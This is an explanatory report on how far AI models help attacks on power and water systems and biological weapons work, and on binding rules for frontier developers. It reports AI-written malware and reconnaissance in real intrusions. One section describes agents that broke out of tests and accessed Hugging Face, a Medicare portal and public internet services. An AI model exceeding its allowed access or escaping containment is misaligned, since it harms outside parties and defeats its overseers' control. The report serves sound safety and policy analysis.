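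Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is more afraid of an accident. His worst reasonable scenario is an attack with an AI component that gets out of control, like a faster version of two attacks in 2017. The malicious program WannaCry hit computers in more than 150 countries, including hospital computers, and another, NotPetya, caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. The argument about expertise doesn't apply to this scenario, because attackers don't need to understand a pumping station to disable the office software a hospital needs to accept ambulances.

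Lee, also a sceptic, thinks the situation is less bad than people like to imagine, though worse than most realise, and that talk of AI acting entirely by itself distracts from attacks already happening. *AI in the Breach*, from his company Dragos, likewise says that the company's investigations have not found attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that current models offer no new abilities specific to industrial systems.

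Orange Cyberdefense, another security company, tracks cyber extortion, in which criminals demand money to restore systems or keep stolen data private. It counted about 1,500 cases in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. AI had no part in some of them, and it did not carry out the whole attack in any case the team studied. Cases grew by about 36% a year from 2020 to 2025. At the current pace, 2026 will end with about 10,000 cases, a rise of 41%, so there is little sign that growth suddenly sped up as AI models got much better at hacking. These criminals want money, however, so the counts are weak evidence about governments that may be preparing for sabotage.

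Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who helped stop WannaCry, offers the explanation that most attackers won't spend money on finding a new software flaw if they can get in for free by deceiving an employee. Attacks with physical effects are also rare. Waterfall, an industrial security vendor, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. The 2026 attacks did limited harm, according to Sabin: some towns told residents to boil their water as a precaution, and the British shutdown didn't affect the country's wider power supply.

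Nearly everyone on both sides accepts that AI makes attackers faster, but they disagree about whether slowness and ignorance were what prevented sabotage. If so, sabotage should become more common as AI improves. But many capable attackers may have refrained because they had nothing to gain from a blackout or feared retaliation, and AI changes neither reason.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The best-documented evidence of what models can do comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's office network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

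AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, since two equally good versions would show a gap that large in the newer one's favour more than one time in ten.

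The second range, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to power and water because it simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part that resembles an office network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability with industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Models also get further when they use more computing. AISI's paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. An attacker with a larger budget could therefore get more out of the same model.

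AISI acknowledges that in the ranges the model starts with access to the network, no defenders are watching, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. A simple calculation shows how much defenders could matter. If each of the 32 steps has the same chance of succeeding, a model that finishes 60% of the time has a success rate of about 98.4% per step, since 0.984³² is about 0.6. If defenders have a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step, the chance of escaping notice through all 32 is 0.95³², or about 19%, and the chance of finishing unnoticed falls from 60% to about 12%. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and real alarms are not independent of each other. They do suggest that modest monitoring could stop most attempts of this length, though an attacker can try many companies.

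Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cyber defence, has come closest to testing AI on a real plant. Its laboratory copy of a factory contained hundreds of devices, including working controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security reports that frontier models met all eight of the firm's objectives, the last of which was to take control of the arm and move it. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The operators had given the models only a rough outline of the network and no engineering documents.

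This weakens the argument that AI can't handle industrial equipment. But the models mostly used familiar weaknesses that a skilled engineer could also have used, and Help Net Security does not report how often each attack succeeded. Local protections also had some effect. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and an equipment setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. The models paused for a person's approval before any physical action. Keeping a city without water for a week would also be much harder than moving a robotic arm, because attackers would have to defeat the backups and the staff trying to restore service.

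Testing a model alone can also underestimate what it can do. In Booz Allen's ranking of 18 models, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. When the firm added a harness, software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos, which had scored 67 points higher. Access to the best model may therefore matter less than it seems. AISI also finds that open-weight models are only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

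### Plans for attacks on water and power

Frenos, a company that sells industrial cybersecurity, tested whether AI models can plan an attack. It gave ten models information about a target, the access already available, the possible actions and a goal. Each model had to put the actions in order, and the researchers used a simulator to check whether the plan would have worked.

The firm advertises 16,980 tests, but most of them were much smaller than a complete plan. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* breaks the total down into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a full plan and 576 simulated runs. The headline success rate of about 90% applies to full plans by three of the ten models. Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* gives the most detailed results:

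| Models | Success in planning a full attack |
|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

The best foreign open-weight model did better than half of the frontier models, so Yeni Şafak's news report can mislead when it contrasts strong commercial models with weak open-weight ones. The large gap among the frontier models is hard to interpret, partly because Frenos did not name them. A low score could mean that a model was bad at planning or that it refused to help.

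The results may understate what the models can do, because Frenos used a simple set-up. Its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better harness would have helped them, Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*. But the test was also easier than a real attack, because Frenos told the models what the target contained, and finding that out is a large part of an attacker's work. The company says that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, and that its research does not show that AI can find a target or carry out an attack without human direction. These admissions are more credible than the headline because Frenos benefits when utilities are worried. The results suggest that some models can help a person who has already got inside a system and gathered information about it.

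### Attacks on real organisations

The clearest real case began in Mexico in December 2025, when an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several government organisations. The victims included a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the operation, most of them malicious programs written by AI, and concluded that Claude had done most of the technical work.

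In January 2026, Claude was exploring the utility's office network when it identified a server that linked the network to the plant's equipment and marked the server as an important target. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems or real knowledge of them. Claude tried to log in to the server but failed, and Dragos found no sign that anyone reached the controls.

Here AI supplied one kind of expertise within hours by recognising a route to the plant. The attack stopped at a password, so it is unknown whether AI could also have supplied the second kind, knowing what to do with the pumps. AI wasn't essential to the rest of the campaign. Gambit Security, the company that uncovered it, says the attacker broke into several of the victims manually, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Investigators could reconstruct the case in such detail because they recovered the attacker's files,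 which more careful attackers may not leave behind.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* says Claude helped a skilled team find weaknesses, move through networks and handle data. People still chose the targets, made the main decisions and checked the results, which sometimes included weaknesses that did not exist. A spy can discard a false report and try again, but a saboteur who acts on one may trigger a safety shutdown, as happened in Saudi Arabia, and alert the operator. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI makes skilled intruders more productive, but weak evidence about whether it helps them cause physical damage.

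The 2026 attacks on American water systems may also have involved AI. In August, five US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts for "reconnaissance and capability development" against a common type of industrial controller (Paganini, 2026, *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*). The agencies called the threat active rather than theoretical. Sabin reports that the controller played a key role in the water attacks, so AI may well have contributed to the preparation. No one has publicly attributed the attacks to AI, but a script could have helped the hackers study the controller without causing the flood itself. The same hackers might also have managed without AI. Some investigators blame suspected Iranian hackers, who had studied such equipment for years.

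### Agents that went beyond their tests

In 2026 AI agents also accessed outside systems without authorisation. The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, and another involved an Australian Medicare portal. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes similar behaviour during an AISI evaluation, where agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the simulated network and used services on the public internet. AISI's security monitoring detected the activity, and staff stopped the tests.

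These incidents show that the containment around a test can fail. They are poor evidence about attacks on power and water systems, because the systems involved were ordinary computers and websites. The agents in the Hugging Face and AISI cases were also working on hacking exercises, so an agent that schedules maintenance or answers customers may not behave the same way.

An AI agent that strayed into a plant's network could still cause an outage without recognizing what it had found. Industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, and Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt essential operations. Such an outage would be a small version of the accident Martin fears. AISI's monitoring stopped the agents in its own test, but a small water company may have nobody watching its network at night.

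### Measurements that would help

AISI plans ranges with active defenders, which would replace the invented 5% in the example above with a measured figure. Researchers could also test how much AI helps attackers at different skill levels. They could give engineers, ordinary hackers and beginners the same copy of a water plant, let half of each group use AI, and record how far everyone gets and how much damage they could do. Dragos is right about AI's present role if it mainly speeds up the engineers. But if beginners with AI start to match engineers without it, a lack of expertise no longer stops attackers.

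Counting real attacks will give a slower answer. A yearly count of about 57 could easily vary by 15 in either direction by chance, so 65 attacks in 2026 would be little evidence of a change, while 120 would be hard to attribute to chance. The count would be more useful if investigators recorded what AI had contributed to each attack, since a war or more internet-connected controllers could also cause a rise.

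Tracking the danger of AI failing in the control room requires a different record. Utilities could report each time an AI system gave a wrong instruction, whether a person caught it, and how long staff took to return to manual control. As with a bank's suppliers, an exercise with the system switched off would provide more evidence. It should preferably take place on a mild day when reservoirs are full.

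## Whether AI helps more people make biological weapons

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Massachusetts put 153 beginners in a biology laboratory for eight weeks and gave half of them AI. The beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work than those with only the internet. Some people think this confirms that laboratory skill can't come from a chatbot, while others reply that the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

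The trial tested only the claim that chatbots and AI agents may let people with little training do what only experts could do before. A separate claim, often confused with this one, is that biological design tools may let experts do something new, such as design a virus that has never existed in nature. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes general-purpose models and design tools as parallel streams of development. People worry mostly about a lone person with a grudge using chatbots, and about a state laboratory or a well-funded group using design tools. Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the other, because a tool that designs genomes is little use to someone who can't keep cells alive, and a virologist doesn't need a chatbot to explain basic laboratory work.

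### More people with the skill

Dario Amodei argues that few people have both the wish to kill many people and the skill to do it. In an essay quoted by Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he fears that AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that one of them will eventually use it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one person in a million wants to start a pandemic and one in 10,000 has the skill. If wish and skill are unrelated, a world of 8 billion people contains 8,000 with the wish, and on average fewer than one of them has the skill. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, 80 people would have both. The example shows why he worries more about wide access than about any particular group.

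Some specialists who test chatbots for AI companies are alarmed by the answers. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot gave him parts of an attack plan he had not asked about, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The companies replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. But Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, told Transformer that getting a complete answer to a typed question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing.

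Warnings became more urgent during 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that in April an international group of experts agreed that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. In September, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety said that a "real societal-scale bioweapon incident" was possible within a year, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The same article reports Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including for help with explosives. This is evidence that violent groups turn to AI for weapons, but it does not show that they want biological ones.

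AI agents could in principle order supplies or run equipment as well as give advice. There is no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

### Skill that text does not convey

The doubters' main argument concerns tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something and can't fully write down. Two people may follow the same instructions, but the experienced one notices that the cells look wrong a day before they die. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from working beside a mentor. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that a textbook can't teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed and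 fix it next time.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected an oral history of the American and Soviet bioweapons programmes, thinks governments misjudge the danger because they treat biology like nuclear technology. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that the real barrier is knowledge that is hard to pass on. She says people conclude that the weapons are easy to make because biological equipment and materials are on sale for legitimate uses.

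The motive to make biological weapons is also rare. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. The usual counterexample is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people on Tokyo's underground in 1995 with nerve gas, a chemical weapon. The cult had also tried biological weapons and failed, despite having trained scientists and plenty of money. The case therefore gives some support to each side, since the cult had the motive but could not carry out the biological attacks.

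One reply is that attackers may not need laboratory skill if machines or contractors do the work. In a study by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 protein-making experiments that a robotic laboratory carried out, and the cost of the protein fell 40% below the previous record. However, people contributed a lot. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that they chose the goal and set the limits, and that the largest gain came when they both improved some of the ingredients and gave GPT-5 new tools. Outsourcing also creates a chance to stop misuse, because a laboratory company can ask who its customer is and what the work is for.

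### Why every stage matters

An attempt to make and use a biological weapon has roughly five stages: planning, obtaining material, laboratory work, production and release. All five have to succeed. If each stage has a 50% chance of success, a made-up figure, the whole attempt has a 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, chance. The table shows how that changes if AI improves one stage or all of them, and gives the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds.

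| Chance of success at each stage | One attempt | At least one of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at all five | 3.1% | 27% |
| 90% at one, 50% at the other four | 5.6% | 44% |
| 70% at all five | 16.8% | 84% |

Raising the chance of success at one stage to 90% makes the whole attempt 1.8 times as likely to succeed, but a smaller improvement at every stage makes it more than five times as likely. A biosecurity official would therefore worry less about a chatbot that helps greatly with planning alone than about one that helps moderately at every stage. The whole attempt also can't be more likely to succeed than its weakest stage. If an attacker has a 1% chance of getting the laboratory work right, the attempt has at most a 1% chance of success, however good the plan is.

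In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera uses a similar calculation to argue for calm. Seven steps at 50% each leave less than a 1% chance of success, and she thinks the odds will stay extremely low even if AI helps with some of the steps. The argument is sound for one unskilled attacker but less reassuring for the world as a whole, because the expected number of successes also depends on how many people try, and a chatbot that makes the task look easier may persuade more of them to start. The steps are also not independent, since someone competent enough to pass one is more likely to pass the next, and a patient attacker can repeat a failed step.

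### The trial with 153 beginners

The Massachusetts trial tested whether AI helps with laboratory work, the stage where doubters think it can't. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without a teacher on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

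Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

AI may still have made a difference that the trial missed. Only nine people finished, so one or two lucky or unlucky ones could decide which group came out ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, and a trial of this size would have detected a difference that large. They calculate that, with so few finishers, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

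The researchers combined results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). The estimate suggests a modest benefit, with an 86% probability that AI helped at all, but the data are also consistent with no benefit. They do make a large effect unlikely. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, draws a similarly cautious conclusion.

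The trial does not justify applying a 1.4-fold benefit to all five stages, as in the example above, where raising each stage from 50% to 70% made success more than five times as likely. The trial did not cover planning an attack, obtaining material or releasing anything, and the estimated benefit for finishing the three core tasks together was only 1.3-fold.

Some of the smaller results favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the other group, of whom 55% succeeded. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, as one would expect if much of the skill has to be seen. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which somewhat weakens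 the tacit knowledge argument, because this was supposed to be hard to learn without a mentor.

### Better answers on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much bigger effect for problems that people can solve at a desk. They gave 57 beginners questions and programming tasks from eight sets relevant to biosecurity, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

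The study has weaknesses. Ten of the participants did all of the written questions, everyone knew whether they were using AI, and a few found some of the questions online. But those problems alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

The two studies used models of about the same age, so better models can't explain the difference between them. The obvious explanation is that the tasks differed, since someone doing an experiment still has to carry it out after getting a correct answer. Beginners were also poor at using AI. According to the Hindustan Times article that quotes Imperiale, leading experts scored an average of 22% on SecureBio's test of laboratory troubleshooting, beginners with AI scored 28%, and the latest models on their own scored between 55% and 61%. Beginners would often have done better by copying the model's answer. This limit could disappear quickly, since using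 a chatbot well is much easier to learn than virology.

### Bad advice

In November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and the think tank RAND, published a new analysis of the Massachusetts trial that weakens the doubters' preferred interpretation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* examines one task in which participants had to choose the right materials from a list before doing anything by hand. The original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and only 12 of them (21%) had succeeded, so most of the failures appeared to come from clumsiness.

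But the participants' notebooks show that many had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method at their last attempt, so the success rate for the manual part may have been as high as 41%. The rate for a typical beginner is probably somewhat lower, because participants who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, much of what looked like missing hands-on skill came from the models' wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better.

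This makes it risky to apply the 2025 result to current models, but it doesn't show how much better beginners would do today. Correct advice would have helped only those who followed it, and more than half of the people with the right materials and method failed anyway.

### Tests of newer models

Most of the public evidence on 2026 models comes from exercises on paper or on a computer. The developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners planned how to reconstruct a virus, some with Reflection's Beam model and some with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Judges scored the plans on 14 points, and Beam's users did worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Because the trial compared two models, it measures what Beam's release adds to the danger, not how much either model helps compared with the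 internet. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports on a planning exercise the company ran with biologists who had doctorates. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. These biologists already had the laboratory skill that beginners lack, so the result suggests that AI can improve even an expert's plan.

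Choosing the next experiment is a closer test of Imperiale's point about failure. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics, gave AI agents the records available at the time, and compared the agents' choices with what the laboratory did next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. These scores may be too harsh, because an agent could lose marks for a sensible choice that differed from the laboratory's. The agents were good at interpreting past results, and often showed that they had the necessary knowledge once given a one-sentence hint. An expert could supply such a hint but a beginner probably couldn't, which suggests that current models help experts more.

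*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that the benefit may depend on how much the user already knows. If so, trials with beginners leave out the people AI helps most. Experts are far fewer than beginners, but each starts much closer to being able to make a weapon.

### Viruses designed by AI

The best evidence for the claim about design tools is *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, published in the journal Science in August 2026. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2, models trained on genomes much as a chatbot is trained on text, to write complete phage genomes based on a well-known natural one. They made about 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked.

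McCarty's *AI-Designed Phages* explains that a virus is harder to design than a single protein because its genes have to work together. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that some AI-designed phages (viruses that infect bacteria) killed bacteria faster than the natural phage, and that mixtures of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to it. Doctors may one day use such phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

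Designing a virus that makes people ill would be much harder than designing these phages. Phages do not infect humans, and the researchers excluded viruses that do from the training data. They started from one of the best-studied genomes in biology and could test hundreds of designs on bacteria in a dish. There is no comparable way to test whether a new virus would spread from person to person. Even so, about 95% of the designs they tested failed. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI designs functional bacteriophages from scratch* expects the method to become more efficient but doubts there will be a great leap, because the data for training such models are limited.

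The researchers chose to leave out human viruses, but others could include them. The study also required a skilled team and a good laboratory, so it doesn't support the claim about beginners. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on the danger and is more concerned about where models made for biology will lead, according to Enikos's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. The summary also reports that Anthropic had blocked suspicious requests about pathogens that appeared to come from state laboratories. Such laboratories would be the users best able to exploit a design tool.

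Someone who designs a virus still has to get the DNA made. A recent headline in Homeland Security News Wire covers new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA, though checks on these orders have weaknesses.

### What developers conclude about their own models

Developers have sorted their findings by thresholds that roughly match the two claims. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that could meaningfully help people with basic training create a known biological threat. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns new ones that could do far more damage. Some laws now use similar thresholds.

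The Hindustan Times article on bioterrorism reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help beginners make biological weapons. That is a much weaker claim than saying the models do help, and it partly reflects a shortage of good tests. The models had overtaken experts on the usual exams, so the companies could no longer use low scores as proof of safety.

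Anthropic's findings about more capable users are harder to interpret. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but has not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Both can be true, because a model may save a competent team months of work without enabling it to make a new kind of weapon. But the line between significant help and CB-2 is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic makes that judgement about its own product.

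Outsiders have checked parts of these conclusions. AISI reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory instructions for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, and two RAND scientists showed that commercial models could help with a particularly difficult step. Relman and other specialists test models for the companies before or after release, though Relman thought one company's added safeguards were insufficient after his test. These checks support the finding that models can supply expert instructions, but they do not show whether a beginner could carry them out, which is what OpenAI's High level and CB-1 are ultimately about.

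Britain has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to *Silicon meets DNA*, the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The companies could therefore supply two-thirds of the money for a lab that may have to contradict them. This funding need not corrupt the lab's work, but it is a good reason for the lab to publish its methods and any unwelcome results.

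### A trial that would settle it

The obvious next step is to repeat the Massachusetts trial with current models and more people. One of the trial's organisers suggests running such trials about twice a year, in advice published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI can do. The first trial cost $1.9 million, roughly as much as a good set of biology test questions. Staff were harder to find than money, because the trial took four people more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap.

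The number of people a new trial needs depends on how large an effect it has to detect. If 6% of beginners finish without AI, the trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 12%. For a rise of 15 percentage points, which METR mentions as an example of a larger effect, about 80 in each group would be enough. The organisers could also give people more than eight weeks, so that more of them finish and a smaller trial can detect the same effect. They should use harmless stand-ins again, but have participants carry out the whole sequence in order. Participants in the first trial worked on separate tasks, some of them simplified.

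The trial should include trained biologists as well as beginners, even though METR's author warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the research is new. For the biologists, the useful measure is probably time saved and mistakes avoided, because many would eventually finish without AI. If beginners with AI finished about as often as trained biologists without it, the argument from hands-on skill would be much weaker. If AI helped only the biologists, the main concern would be people who already work in laboratories, and safeguards designed to stop amateurs would be aimed at the wrong people.

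Before the trial starts, the organisers should ask specialists to predict the results and ask developers how they would respond to each possible outcome. In 2025 a panel of experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Only 5% did. Because the prediction was on record, several people lowered their estimates of the risk.

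## The case for binding rules on AI developers

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to regulate companies like itself. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" that could change as the technology does. OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company preparing to go public has its own reasons to want one predictable set of rules, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the rules are good. But the argument for binding rules is older than OpenAI's request and doesn't depend on the company's motives.

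Only a few companies can build a frontier model, and inspecting a few laboratories is much easier than watching millions of users. Dangerous abilities also tend to come with general improvement. A model that gets better at finding software errors for programmers to fix also gets better at finding ones intruders can exploit, even if nobody set out to build a hacking tool. Developers also control who can test a model before release. Outsiders such as David Relman and AISI have tested some models early, but they needed the company's permission.

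Supporters of binding rules argue that a developer can profit from releasing a dangerous model too early, even though it has a reputation to protect. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model has one chance in 1,000 of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Three more months of tests and safeguards would remove the danger but cost the company $100 million in sales. The expected benefit to society is ten times the cost of the delay. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, even if courts award its victims more, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million. It does better by releasing the model now, especially if a rival is about to do the same. A rule that binds every developer would remove the advantage of releasing first.

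### From the threshold to the fine

Lawmakers first have to decide which developers to cover. A developer needs to know whether the law applies before training a model, when nobody can measure what the model will do, so existing laws base coverage on the amount of computing used in training. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Only a handful of models exceed it today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

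The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. The three state laws also cover only general-purpose models, so they leave out biological design tools such as Evo 2, which in any case took far less computing power to train.

The developer sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a beginner make a known biological weapon, and tests the model against them. If the model crosses one, the developer adds safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or limiting access to trusted users. After release, the developer reports serious incidents to a government office. An outside auditor may check whether the developer kept its promises, and the government can fine it if it did not.

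Binding rules depend on tests that can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. The usual biology tests no longer can, which is partly why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 as a precaution. But if every new model counts as dangerous, a developer gains nothing by building a less dangerous one.

Laboratory trials like the one in Massachusetts measure the danger more directly, but they are too slow to repeat for every release. A more practical approach would be to run them occasionally to find out which cheap tests predict real uplift, then use those tests for each release. Developers would also have to keep testing after release, because customers can add abilities that a test of the model alone would miss, as Booz Allen did when it gave Claude Sonnet 5 a harness.

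### Europe and three American states

The EU's AI Act has the broadest rules. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show they meet the Act's duties in some other way. OpenAI's requests to Congress resemble a system that Brussels "has just agreed to thin out", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

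California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch" because it relies mainly on transparency. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In Illinois, SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit.

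| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
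| Outside check | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The laws differ most in their fines. If the company in the example has a turnover of $10 billion, the EU could fine it up to $300 million for skipping the tests. Since the delay costs $100 million, a fine that size would deter the company if it thought the chance of paying was more than one in three. A $1 million fine under the American laws would not deter it even if it were certain to pay, so those laws have to rely on the embarrassment of a public lawsuit, which may be considerable for a company that sells to banks and governments.

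Regulators have little experience of enforcing such rules. The AI Act's timetable gave the European Commission the power to fine these developers only from August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents every year from January 2027, which should give a first idea of how much companies report.

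### Which of the three dangers the laws cover

In California, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that causes "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy from a database of AI laws, adds that the model must do one of three things:

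- give "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Illinois and New York use the same definition. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York adopted it in an amendment, replacing its original definition.

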